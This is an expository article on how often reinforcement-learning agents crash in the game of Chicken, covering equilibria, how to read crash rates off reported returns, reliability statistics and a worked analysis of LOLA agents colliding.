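# How often deep reinforcement learners crash in the game of Chicken

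## The game of Chicken and what counts as a crash

Chicken is a two-player game that game theorists use to study conflicts in which each side wants the other to back down and both do badly if neither backs down. It is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. A driver who swerves loses face, a driver who holds course against a swerving opponent wins, and two drivers who both hold course collide. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove and use it to model animals contesting food or territory. In politics it has long been used to describe nuclear brinkmanship. Computer scientists use it to study what happens when two programs learn by trial and error while playing each other. A crash is the outcome in which both players hold course, and the crash rate is the share of rounds that end in one. Even players who reason perfectly can crash in some rounds,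 at a rate that depends on the payoffs.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Both players choose at the same moment between two actions, swerve and straight. (Authors also label these cooperate and defect, dove and hawk, or chicken and dare.) Since the game is the same for either player, four payoffs describe it completely. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, write them with the usual letters:

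| A player's own payoff | Other player swerves | Other player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | R | S |
| Straight | T | P |

The game is Chicken when T > R > S > P. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P is greater than S, so going straight (defecting) is the better choice whatever the other player does. In Chicken, it is better only if the other player swerves. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) describes Chicken as a dilemma with greed and without fear, because a player can gain by exploiting someone who yields but has no reason to go straight in self-defence.

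A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Chicken has three. In the two pure equilibria, one player always goes straight and the other always swerves, so they never crash. The swerving player would do better with the roles reversed, but if it went straight too, it would get P instead of S. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could go straight and get T instead of R. A crash is not an equilibrium either, because either player could swerve and get S instead of P. So if two learners crash round after round, each could get a better payoff by swerving, even if the other kept going straight.

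In the remaining equilibrium both players randomise. Suppose the other player goes straight with probability q. Swerving then earns (1 − q)R + qS on average, and going straight earns (1 − q)T + qP. Compared with swerving, going straight gains T − R whenever the other player swerves and loses S − P whenever it does not. Swerving therefore pays better when

q(S − P) > (1 − q)(T − R),

which rearranges to

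q > (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

The right-hand side is the straight threshold, the probability of the other player going straight above which swerving has the higher expected payoff. (Sasidevan and Sinha give the formula for the probability of yielding, which is one minus this.) When the other player goes straight with exactly this probability, both actions have the same expected payoff. If both players go straight with this probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is the mixed equilibrium. The players randomise independently, so the crash rate at the mixed equilibrium, which is the chance that both go straight in the same round, is the square of the straight threshold.

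How high that is depends entirely on the payoffs, and experimenters have chosen very different ones. The first row below is the example in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). The payoffs with a crash at −5 come from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which trained language models to play the game. Those with a crash at −10 come from *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026), which compared ordinary learners with simulated humans. The last row sets the crash at −100.

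| R, S, T, P | Straight threshold | Crash rate at the mixed equilibrium | Average payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 7, 0 | 1/3 | 11.1% | 4.67 |
| 2, 1, 3, −5 | 1/7 | 2.0% | 1.86 |
| 0, −1, 1, −10 | 1/10 | 1% | −0.10 |
| 0, −1, 1, −100 | 1/100 | 0.01% | −0.01 |

If two players each choose their move by tossing a fair coin, they crash in 25% of rounds under any of these payoffs, so 25% is a useful baseline for players that have learned nothing.

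In the bottom two rows, the crash payoff drops from −10 to −100. In theory, players at the mixed equilibrium then crash a hundred times less often and earn slightly more on average. Their expected loss from crashing falls from 0.1 per round (1% of 10) to 0.01 (0.01% of 100), because the crash rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the damage. Measured relative to swerving, the expected loss is the squared threshold times S − P. This falls as the crash gets worse, provided S − P is larger than T − R, as it is in every row of the table.

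That result holds only for players at the equilibrium. Players who choose by coin toss lose an average of 2.5 per round to crashes when a crash loses them 10, and 25 per round when it loses them 100. Learning programs start out closer to coin-tossing than to equilibrium, and many keep making occasional random choices to explore, which causes crashes however bad the payoff is.

### How the players learn

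Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts to take high-reward actions more often. Its return is the sum of its rewards over a stretch of play. Albrecht and colleagues point out that agents in this field normally start without knowing the payoffs, including their own. An agent that starts this way in Chicken can learn the payoff for a crash only by crashing.

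A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a single round of Chicken, it is one number, the probability of going straight. In repeated play, it may also depend on earlier rounds. For instance, Waldner and colleagues ran some agents with no memory and others that observed the last two rounds.

One of the two main ways to improve a policy is to use Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's running estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given situation. In the simplest form of the method, the agent updates the estimate after every round by moving it a small fraction of the way towards the payoff it just received. Waldner and colleagues set this fraction, the learning rate, to 0.01, so one crash at −10 lowers an estimate of 1 for going straight to 0.89. The agent then picks the action with the higher Q-value, except that with probability ε, the exploration rate,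 it picks at random to keep testing the alternative. Waldner and colleagues started ε at 0.3 and let it decay to 0.01.

Policy gradient methods skip the estimates and shift the probabilities themselves in whatever direction raises the expected return. Take an agent that goes straight with probability p against an opponent that goes straight with probability q. With the usual way of encoding p, the size and direction of the push are

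p(1 − p) × [(1 − q)(T − R) − q(S − P)].

The bracket changes sign exactly at the straight threshold, so the agent learns to go straight against an opponent below the threshold and to swerve against one above it. The factor in front of the bracket is close to 0 when p is close to 1. An agent that has become nearly certain to go straight therefore hardly learns, because it almost never tries swerving.

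In a game this small, an agent can store its Q-values or probabilities in a short table. When it has to act on images or a long history of play, a neural network replaces the table, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning. Adjusting the network's weights after one experience also changes its output in other situations, which can help or hurt.

These methods were designed for a single agent in an environment whose behavior doesn't change. A naive learner applies them unchanged to a game, improving its own return while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues call this approach independent learning and say its main weakness is that the other player is also learning, so the environment does change. They report a theoretical analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes in which independent Q-learners with infinitely small learning steps converge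 to a Nash equilibrium in games of Chicken's type only under certain conditions.

The remaining terms describe who plays whom. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-play. In algorithm self-play, both agents use the same learning method but each has its own policy. In policy self-play, a single policy plays against itself. In population training, an agent trains against many policies, which may include earlier versions of itself. A training run is one complete training of a pair or population from one random seed. Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it did not train with, which may well come from a different training run of the same algorithm.

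### One policy on both sides, or two

The difference between the two kinds of self-play is large in Chicken. If one policy controls both players and cannot distinguish them from its observations, both go straight with the same probability q. The policy therefore cannot make one player always go straight and the other always swerve. The probability that exactly one player swerves is 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half.

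If the shared policy learns naively, it moves toward the mixed equilibrium. Swerving has the higher expected payoff whenever q is above the straight threshold, so q falls, and the reverse happens whenever q is below it. Evolutionary biologists reached the same result for a single population that plays against itself, and Sasidevan and Sinha note that only the mixed equilibrium passes the biologists' test of stability. The crash rates in the table above, from 11.1% down to 0.01%, are therefore the natural prediction for policy self-play without a cue.

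Those crashes happen because each copy treats the other as fixed. Sasidevan and Sinha propose a different standard, the co-action equilibrium, in which a player assumes that an identical player will arrive at the same strategy and picks the probability of swerving that is best if both use it. If 2R is at least T + S, as it is for all four sets of payoffs above, the best choice is to always swerve. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether two human strangers should reason this way. The assumption is true for two copies of one policy, but a naive learner doesn't use it.

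Two agents with separate policies can come to behave differently. If one agent's probability of going straight drifts slightly above the threshold, its partner earns more reward by swerving and so goes straight less often. That makes going straight even more rewarding for the first agent, and the gap widens until one always goes straight and the other always yields. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) finds that the mixed equilibrium, which lies on the line where both players act alike, is unstable, while the two pure equilibria are stable. Which of the two a pair reaches depends on chance. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained ten separate pairs of naive learners, and every pair settled on one of the pure equilibria.

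A shared policy can also avoid crashes if it has a cue, such as a traffic light at a crossing. This is called a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. In Albrecht and colleagues' example, with payoffs 6, 2, 7, 0, the signal picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only the first player goes straight, or only the second does. A player told to swerve knows that the other goes straight with probability one half. Obeying earns 4 on average and disobeying earns 3.5, so the player obeys. The players never crash, and each averages 5, compared with 4.67 at the mixed equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a version in which the signal recommends mutual swerving half the time, for a combined payoff of 10.5, and confirms that no correlated equilibrium of that game does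 better. It also stresses that independent policies cannot produce such a pattern by themselves, whatever their probabilities.

A cue from within the game is enough, such as a "player one" label or a different starting position on a map. Memory of earlier rounds also works, since a shared policy could learn that whoever went straight last time goes straight again. The players would still risk a crash in the opening rounds, until by chance one went straight and the other swerved.

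### Four ways to count crashes

A statement that some algorithm "crashes 5% of the time" can refer to at least four different quantities.

The crash rate during training covers every round the agents play while they learn. Two agents that start by choosing at random crash in about 25% of rounds, and the rate usually changes as they adjust. The average over training depends on how long training lasts, because the early rounds make up a smaller share of a longer run. It also includes crashes caused by exploration. This is the relevant rate when agents learn in a setting where crashes do real damage.

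The crash rate of the trained pair comes from a separate evaluation, in which learning has stopped and the experimenter has usually switched exploration off. Garcia Segura and colleagues had each pair play 100 games of 20 rounds after training. Over those 2,000 rounds a pair at the mixed equilibrium of their game would crash about 41 times, which is easy to notice. With a crash payoff of −100 the expected number would be 0.2, and an evaluation of that length would most likely record no crash at all. (Many papers publish only average returns, from which a reader must work the crash rate out.)

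Another measure is the share of training runs that end stuck in the crash, with both agents going straight in every round. Pooling rounds across runs can hide this share. If one run in twenty ends stuck and the other nineteen never crash, the crash rate across all evaluation rounds is 5%, the same as if each of the twenty pairs crashed in one round out of twenty. In the first case learning occasionally fails completely, while in the second the pairs never fully settle who yields. Because the permanent crash is not an equilibrium, a stuck run has to be explained by how the agents learned. For instance, two policy gradient agents may both have become nearly certain of going straight before either had learned how bad the crash payoff is.

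Crashes with strangers, the crash rate in cross-play, can be high even when the other three are low. For example, the average payoffs of Garcia Segura and colleagues' ten pairs imply that the first player went straight in five pairs and the second player in the other five. If someone matched first players with second players from different runs, and each agent kept to its habit, 25 of the 90 possible matches would bring together two agents that both go straight. That is a crash rate of 28%, slightly above the 25% expected from tossing coins, even though the agents had settled with their own partners on who yields. Those 25 pairs would crash in every round, and the other 65 would never crash.

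## What average returns reveal and hide about crashes

With some payoffs, a reader can calculate the crash rate exactly from the two players' published average returns. With others, a pair that never crashes can have the same average returns as a pair that crashes in a quarter of its rounds.

### Recovering the crash rate from two returns

Let x be the share of rounds that end in a crash and a the share in which both players swerve. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares in which only the first or only the second player goes straight. The four shares add up to 1, and the players' average returns per round are

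r₁ = aR + e₁T + e₂S + xP

r₂ = aR + e₁S + e₂T + xP.

Their sum is 2aR + (e₁ + e₂)(T + S) + 2xP. If T + S = 2R, every outcome except the crash pays the pair the same total, 2R, so only crashes can lower the sum. It becomes 2R(1 − x) + 2xP, which rearranges to

x = (2R − r₁ − r₂) / (2R − 2P).

Three of the four sets of payoffs in the previous section meet this condition, and the exception is 6, 2, 7, 0. Take the game with payoffs 0, −1, 1, −10 and suppose a paper reports average returns of 0.55 and −0.95. They add up to −0.40, so the pair crashed in 0.40/20 = 2% of rounds. The gap between the returns also gives the difference between e₁ and e₂, because r₁ − r₂ = (e₁ − e₂)(T − S). Here the gap is 1.5 and T − S is 2, so e₁ exceeds e₂ by 75 percentage points. The returns don't show whether both players swerved in the other 23% of rounds or took turns yielding.

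A reader needs both players' returns to work out the crash rate. With a crash payoff of −100, a player that averages −1 may have yielded in every round and never crashed, or gone straight in every round and crashed in 2 out of 101. The partner's return shows which happened, since it is +1 if the player always yielded and −2.96 if the player always went straight. The average of the two returns is also enough, because the formula uses only their sum, but an average that leaves out one side is not. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest scored by such an average, the per-capita return of the agents under test, which excludes the partners that the organisers supplied.

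Rounding limits how precisely the crash rate can be calculated from average returns. A return printed to two decimals can be off by up to 0.005, the sum of two by 0.01, and the crash rate by 0.01/(2R − 2P). That is 0.07 percentage points with payoffs 2, 1, 3, −5, and 0.05 with payoffs 0, −1, 1, −10. With a crash payoff of −100 in place of −10, the error falls to 0.005 points, but the crash rates to be measured are smaller too. At the mixed equilibrium of that game, each player averages −0.01, and the formula gives a crash rate between 0.005% and 0.015%, which is barely distinguishable from zero. If the paper printed only one decimal, both returns would round to zero and the formula would give a crash rate of zero.

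The formula also assumes that the reported returns are plain averages of the payoffs. Some papers report totals per game, which the reader must first divide by the number of rounds. Others discount later rounds, so the formula gives a crash rate weighted towards the early ones. Returns logged during training give only the crash rate during training.

### Payoffs that leave only a range

With payoffs 6, 2, 7, 0, the pair earns 12 in total when both swerve, 9 when only one does, and 0 when they crash. A low total can therefore come from crashes or from one player exploiting the other. If each player averages 4.5, they may have never crashed and taken equal turns swerving, since (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. But they may also have swerved together in 75% of rounds and crashed in the other 25%, since 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

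To find the limits in general, let m be the average of the two returns, E = (T + S)/2 the average payoff when exactly one player yields, and e = e₁ + e₂ the share of such rounds. Then

R − m = e(R − E) + x(R − P).

The left-hand side is the pair's shortfall compared with mutual swerving. When R is greater than E, crashes explain as much of the shortfall as possible if e is zero. They explain as little as possible if the players never swerved together, so that every round without a crash was one-sided. The crash rate therefore satisfies

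(E − m)/(E − P) ≤ x ≤ (R − m)/(R − P),

where the lower limit is 0 if the expression on the left is negative. When T + S is greater than 2R the two limits change places, and when T + S = 2R they coincide and reduce to the recovery formula. Some pairs whose behaviour is known show how wide the range can be with payoffs 6, 2, 7, 0:

| Behaviour of the pair | Average return | True crash rate | Range from the returns |
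|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss a coin | 3.75 | 25% | 16.7% to 37.5% |
| Exactly one yields, each equally often | 4.5 | 0% | 0% to 25% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.67 | 11.1% | 0% to 22.2% |
| Both obey the signal described earlier | 5 | 0% | 0% to 16.7% |
| Both always swerve | 6 | 0% | 0% |

A pair that averages below 4.5 in this game must have crashed at least sometimes, but a pair can average between 4.5 and 6 with or without crashing.

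The gap between the two returns can narrow the range of possible crash rates, because e must be at least |r₁ − r₂|/(T − S). If the players average 7 and 2, this minimum is 5/5 = 1, so every round was one-sided and the pair never crashed. However, papers usually report returns averaged over training runs, which can hide the gap. If only the first player goes straight in half of the runs and only the second does in the other half, both reported returns are 4.5 and the range is again 0% to 25%, although the returns from each run would show that the crash rate was zero.

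In half of Garcia Segura and colleagues' ten naive pairs, the first player yields, and in the other half, the second does. Each position therefore averages about 2 across the ten pairs, which is also what each player earns when both always swerve. The formula still gives the correct crash rate of zero because these payoffs meet its condition, but the averages no longer show that one side gave way in every round.

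Average returns determine the crash rate more precisely when the crash payoff is more severe. The range of possible crash rates is widest when m equals E, where it spans (R − E)/(R − P). In the game with payoffs 6, 2, 7, 0, that is 25 percentage points. If the crash payoff were −100 instead of 0, it would be 1.4 percentage points.

### One stuck run in ten

Suppose a researcher trains ten pairs with payoffs 0, −1, 1 and −100 and scores each pair by the average of its two returns, which is 0 if the players never crash. Nine pairs score 0, and the tenth, which always crashes, scores −100. The mean is −10, so the formula gives a crash rate of 10%, even though none of the ten pairs crashes at that rate.

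The usual alternatives to the mean don't reflect the stuck run. The median, the score in the middle of the ranking, is 0 and would still be 0 with four stuck runs out of ten. The interquartile mean, which averages the runs left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters, is also 0 and stays there until more than a quarter of the runs are stuck. By either measure, this algorithm would rank above one whose pairs all crash in 1% of rounds and score −1, despite crashing ten times as often.

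In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms across a suite of tasks, because most researchers can do only 3 to 10 runs per task. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the results. The medians of these sets varied so much that a reliable comparison would have needed 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean varied less, since a few extreme runs hardly change it. This is useful for ranking algorithms, but it can hide extreme runs, which may be the main finding in Chicken.

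Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting this figure alongside confidence intervals, every run's score, and a performance profile, which is a curve showing the share of runs above each possible score. A profile of the ten pairs would show 90% of runs above −50, compared with 100% for a safe algorithm.

The mean return reflects crashes but doesn't show how they are distributed across runs. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) reports a mean of −85.96 for one pairing in the game, with a crash payoff of −100. A mean of −86 could come from an algorithm that crashes in every round of 86% of runs and never crashes in the rest, or from one that crashes in 86% of rounds in every run. A user could train several pairs and keep a good one in the first case, but not in the second, where every run crashes at the same rate. The standard deviation across runs would help distinguish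 the two cases, since it would be about 35 in the first and near 0 in the second.

Still, a standard deviation describes a split set of runs poorly. In the example with one stuck run it is 30, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean, −40 to +20, leaves out the stuck run and includes positive scores that no pair can reach. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) found this problem in single-agent training. The study ran two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated robot tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores passed a test for the bell-shaped distribution that the standard deviation suits. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

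Tanaka and Mahmood point out that confidence intervals measure uncertainty about the average rather than the spread between runs, so they shrink as runs accumulate, however much the runs differ. They propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, along with plots that highlight the individual runs at those percentiles. With 100 pairs, that range would extend down to −100 if ten were stuck, but not if only three were. Tanaka and Mahmood concede that they have no theoretical reason for leaving out 5% at each end.

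### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst share α of outcomes, where the analyst chooses α. For the ten pairs, the worst 10% of runs is the stuck run, so CVaR at 10% is −100. At 20%, the average also includes one good run, so CVaR is −50. At 100%, it equals the mean, −10. When a share s of runs is stuck and the others never crash, CVaR is −100 × s/α, or −100 if s is larger than α. A reported CVaR is therefore hard to interpret without α.

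In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) included CVaR in a set of standard measures for the field. They separated dispersion, the width of a distribution, from risk, the weight of its lower tail. They measured dispersion by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. That gap is 0 for the ten pairs, so a measure of risk is needed as well. They applied CVaR to the final scores of training runs, to repeated trials of one trained policy, and to drops in performance during training, both from one evaluation to the next and from the best level so far. Among the nine algorithms they tested, those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures.

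Their formula needs care in a game like Chicken, where many runs get the same score. It averages all outcomes at or below the α-quantile, the score that separates the worst share α from the rest. With α at 20%, the quantile of the ten scores is 0. Every run scores 0 or less, so the formula averages all ten and returns −10, whereas the two worst runs average −50.

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of α. The table compares ten runs of which one is stuck with ten runs that each crash in 10% of rounds:

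| Measure | One run stuck, nine never crash | Every run crashes in 10% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −10 | −10 |
| Median | 0 | −10 |
| Interquartile mean | 0 | −10 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 30 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | −100 | −10 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of all rounds | −100 | −100 |

Over runs, CVaR separates the two algorithms clearly. Over pooled rounds it cannot, because both crash in a tenth of all rounds.

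Different measures of the worst outcomes can also rank algorithms differently. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) trains five cooperating agents to defend a simulated computer network. It reports mean return, the average return over the worst 10% of episodes, and the share of catastrophic episodes, in which the average alert level exceeds a fixed threshold. Two versions of one algorithm, which use different types of neural network to process the agents' observations, have nearly equal mean returns of −3,937 and −3,979. The second version does better on its worst 10% of episodes (−5,864 against −6,226) but has more catastrophic episodes (3.5% against 1.5%).

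The gap in catastrophes may be due to chance. The lower rate is based on 3 catastrophes in 200 episodes from a single training run, and its 95% interval is about 0.5% to 4.3%. A third version, which penalises costly defensive actions, had no catastrophes in 600 episodes, although its mean return of −6,992 was well below those of the other two.

### How much a clean test proves

All these measures describe crashes that happened during the test. Suppose a trained pair plays n independent rounds and never crashes. If its true crash rate is x, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − x)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

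x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson derived the limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004) for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect. For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues stated this rule for n above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

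After 2,000 rounds without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 0.15%. Whether that is low enough depends on the crash payoff. With payoffs 2, 1, 3, −5, crashes at this rate would lower each player's average payoff by about 0.01 per round compared with mutual swerving. With a crash payoff of −100, they would lower it by 0.15, 15 times the expected loss from crashes at the mixed equilibrium. A researcher would need about 30,000 crash-free rounds to show that a pair crashes less often than players at that equilibrium.

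The sample size for estimating how often runs get stuck is the number of training runs, which is nearly always small. If none of ten runs gets stuck, the true share could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With five runs, the limit is 45%. Ruling out a share above 5% takes 59 runs with none stuck, and ruling out a share above 1% takes 299. An algorithm that gets stuck in one run out of ten will show no stuck run in 59% of five-run experiments. Computing a confidence interval by resampling those five runs doesn't help, because resampling only reuses scores already in the data.

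Pooling the rounds limits only the average crash rate of the pairs already trained. If ten pairs each play 2,000 rounds without a crash, the upper limit on that average is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. The next pair trained could still get stuck crashing, and the experiment provides only ten observations of how often that happens.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions about one text are not independent. They also warn against the textbook error bar for a proportion, ±1.96 × √(x(1 − x)/n), which has zero width when a test records no failures. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard correction for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. If none of ten runs gets stuck, the Wilson interval for the rate of stuck runs extends from 0 to 28%.

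When policies are simple enough, researchers can calculate the crash rate exactly instead of estimating it from sampled rounds. If two players without memory each go straight with probability 1%, they crash in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of rounds. Lu and colleagues calculate returns directly from the agents' policies in this way. Doing so removes the uncertainty from sampling rounds, but results can still vary between training runs.

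### Looking for rare crashes on purpose

Larger policies need simulation, and repeating ordinary play may not be enough. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise organisations that run several language-model agents together. They recommend repeated simulation to estimate how likely failures are, but warn that repetition alone can miss rare ones. For those, they prefer to stress the system deliberately, for example by placing a malfunctioning agent among the others. In Chicken, a tester could pair an agent with a partner that always goes straight and see whether the agent ever yields.

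Reid and colleagues also suggest estimating the failure rate in real use by multiplying the rate observed in simulation by a safety factor. If crashes are so rare that none occur in simulation, this estimate is zero whatever the factor. It would be better to multiply the upper confidence limit on the crash rate.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, choose each test by how likely and how harmful a failure looks, and adjust their choices as results come in. They replayed 824 recorded trials of agents on 70 airline customer-service scenarios. With 50 trials, their method found 86% of the failures that a perfect search could have found, weighted by impact, compared with 25% when they spread the trials evenly. Each agent worked alone, so these figures are weak evidence about crash rates, but the method could also be used to look for crashes in Chicken. In the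 earlier cross-play example, 25 of 90 possible matches crash in every round. Playing one round of each match would reveal all 25, while thousands more rounds between the original partners would reveal none. However, the crashes found by a targeted search can't be used directly to estimate the crash rate in ordinary play.

Importance sampling recovers the crash rate. The tester makes failures more common, then gives each one less weight in proportion to how much more common it has become. If the two players who each go straight 1% of the time are made to each go straight in half of the rounds, they crash in about 25% of them. Each crash then counts as (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of 25% × 0.0004 = 0.01%. A hundred rounds give a usable estimate, while ordinary play would need tens of thousands. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists this as one of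 the two usual ways to estimate the risk of rare events. It also cautions that the method causes many failures during testing, which is harmless in a matrix game but not with real vehicles.

The other usual way is to extrapolate from milder cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each of a limited set of queries, then projects from the most dangerous ones to the far larger number it will receive in use. This works only if the later queries resemble those in the test. Applying the method to Chicken means assuming that later partners resemble the test partners, an assumption that fails in cross-play.

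### The figures a results table needs

The most useful addition to a paper on Chicken would be the number of rounds with each of the four outcomes, listed separately for every training run. For ten runs that is forty whole numbers. From them a reader can work out both returns, the crash rate, who yielded to whom, and every measure in this section, whatever the payoffs. Where space allows only a summary, the example with one stuck run could look like this:

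| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | 0, −1, 1, −100 |
| Phase and exploration rate | Evaluation, ε = 0 |
| Pairing | Each agent with its training partner |
| Training runs and rounds per run | 10 runs, 2,000 rounds each |
| Mean return of the pair | −10 |
| Return of the worst run | −100 |
| Runs that crash in every round | 1 of 10 (95% interval 2% to 40%) |
| Crashes in the other runs | 0 in 18,000 rounds (at most 0.017%) |

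The table should have separate columns for training and cross-play. For training, it should give the total number of crashes as well as the crash rate, because the rate depends on the length of the run. For cross-play, it should give the number of distinct matches and how many of them have a crash in every round.

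## Naive learners and LOLA agents with a crash payoff of −100

The mean return of −85.96 discussed above comes from two copies of LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA agent takes into account that the other player is also learning, and changes its own behavior partly to influence what that player learns next, which researchers call opponent shaping. Lu and colleagues tested every pairing of LOLA and three other algorithms, including each with itself, in Chicken with payoffs 0, −1, 1 and −100. Two LOLA agents crashed in 86% of rounds, while agents in the other nine pairings crashed in at most about 0.15%.

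### Four algorithms in ten pairings

Lu and colleagues list a discount factor for their two repeated games but none for Chicken, so Chicken appears to be a single-round game, in which a policy is one number. To set each agent's initial policy, they drew a number from a standard normal distribution and converted it into a probability, which is 50% on average and lies between 27% and 73% about two-thirds of the time. Both agents then updated their policies 100 times. Lu and colleagues calculated payoffs and gradients exactly instead of sampling rounds. They ran each experiment ten times, with a batch of 4,096 games in each run.

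The naive learner follows its own gradient with a learning rate of 1. LOLA adds a term for the other player's next update.

M-MAML, a baseline that Lu and colleagues built, learns only a starting policy. It searches for the one that will earn the most over the next 100 updates, then updates from it exactly as a naive learner does.

M-FOS, the paper's proposed method, replaces the gradient step with a small neural network. The network takes both players' current policies as input and outputs the agent's next policy. Its reward is the total payoff over all 100 updates, so it can learn to accept a loss now if that changes the other player's policy in a way that benefits it later. It needs no knowledge of how the other player learns, but it trains against the opponent it will face. To train M-FOS against itself, the experimenters first paired it mostly with naive learners, then gradually replaced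 them with M-FOS agents.

The paper's table gives only average payoffs. Since T + S = 2R in this game, the recovery formula applies, and the crash rate is the pair's combined loss divided by 200. The last column below shows crash rates calculated this way, which don't appear in the paper.

| Pairing | Average payoffs | Derived crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and LOLA | −85.96 each | 86% |
| M-FOS with a learned starting policy, and LOLA | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.5% |
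| M-MAML and M-MAML | −0.15 each | 0.15% |
| M-FOS and M-MAML | 0.86 and −1.08 | 0.11% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.94 and 0.87 | 0.035% |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.97 and −1.03 | 0.03% |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.94 and −0.97 | 0.015% |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −0.01 each | 0.01% |
| LOLA and M-MAML | 0.40 and −0.42 | 0.01% |
| M-MAML and naive learner | 0.27 and −0.27 | 0% |
| Naive learner and naive learner | 0.0 each | 0% |

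Rounding makes most of these figures uncertain by 0.005 percentage points, so the differences among the lowest ones mean little. The figures for the naive pair and the M-FOS variant are uncertain by 0.05 points because the paper gives their payoffs to only one decimal place.

LOLA does well against every opponent except another LOLA agent. It earns close to the maximum payoff of 1 against naive learners, and it makes even M-FOS swerve.

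### How LOLA differentiates through the other player's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues designed LOLA to make selfish learners cooperate (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2017). In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. LOLA agents also did better than naive learners when Lu and colleagues ran that game themselves. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.09 and two naive learners −1.98, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2.

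A naive learner treats the other player's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead predicts the other player's policy after one naive learning step, estimates its own payoff after that step, and differentiates the estimate with respect to its own policy. Because the predicted step depends on the LOLA agent's policy, the derivative includes the effect of changing that policy on the other player's update.

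In this game the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the LOLA agent goes straight with probability p and the other player with probability q. The LOLA agent's expected payoff is

p − q − 100pq.

Learners of this kind adjust the log-odds of going straight, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%. With a learning rate of 1, a naive opponent will change its log-odds by

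q(1 − q)(1 − 100p).

If both players start at 50%, that is 0.25 × (−49) = −12.25, a huge step towards swerving. The more often the LOLA agent goes straight, the larger the step becomes. Since the LOLA agent earns more when the other player swerves, it has a reason to go straight more often that a naive learner lacks. Differentiating gives the full push on its own log-odds:

p(1 − p) × [1 − 100q + 100(q(1 − q))²(1 + 100p)].

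A naive learner would use only the part 1 − 100q, and the rest is the shaping term. (Foerster and colleagues dropped a further term, which matters below.) When both agents go straight 50% of the time, the naive part is −49 and the shaping term is +319. Their sum, multiplied by 0.25, is about 67, so a single update raises the agent's log-odds of going straight from 0 to about 67. Log-odds of 4.6 would already mean going straight 99% of the time.

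This works against a naive learner. LOLA's log-odds rise by 67 while the naive learner's fall by 12.25. After that, LOLA goes straight and the naive learner swerves. The payoffs would be 1 for LOLA and −1 for the naive learner, close to the 0.94 and −0.97 in the table.

When both players use LOLA, each player's log-odds of going straight rise by 67. Each agent calculates its step assuming that the other will take a naive step towards swerving, but neither does. They then crash in every round, and further updates change almost nothing because p(1 − p) is now almost zero. Lu and colleagues also report that after one update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability, and it seems to keep doing so whether or not the other player swerves.

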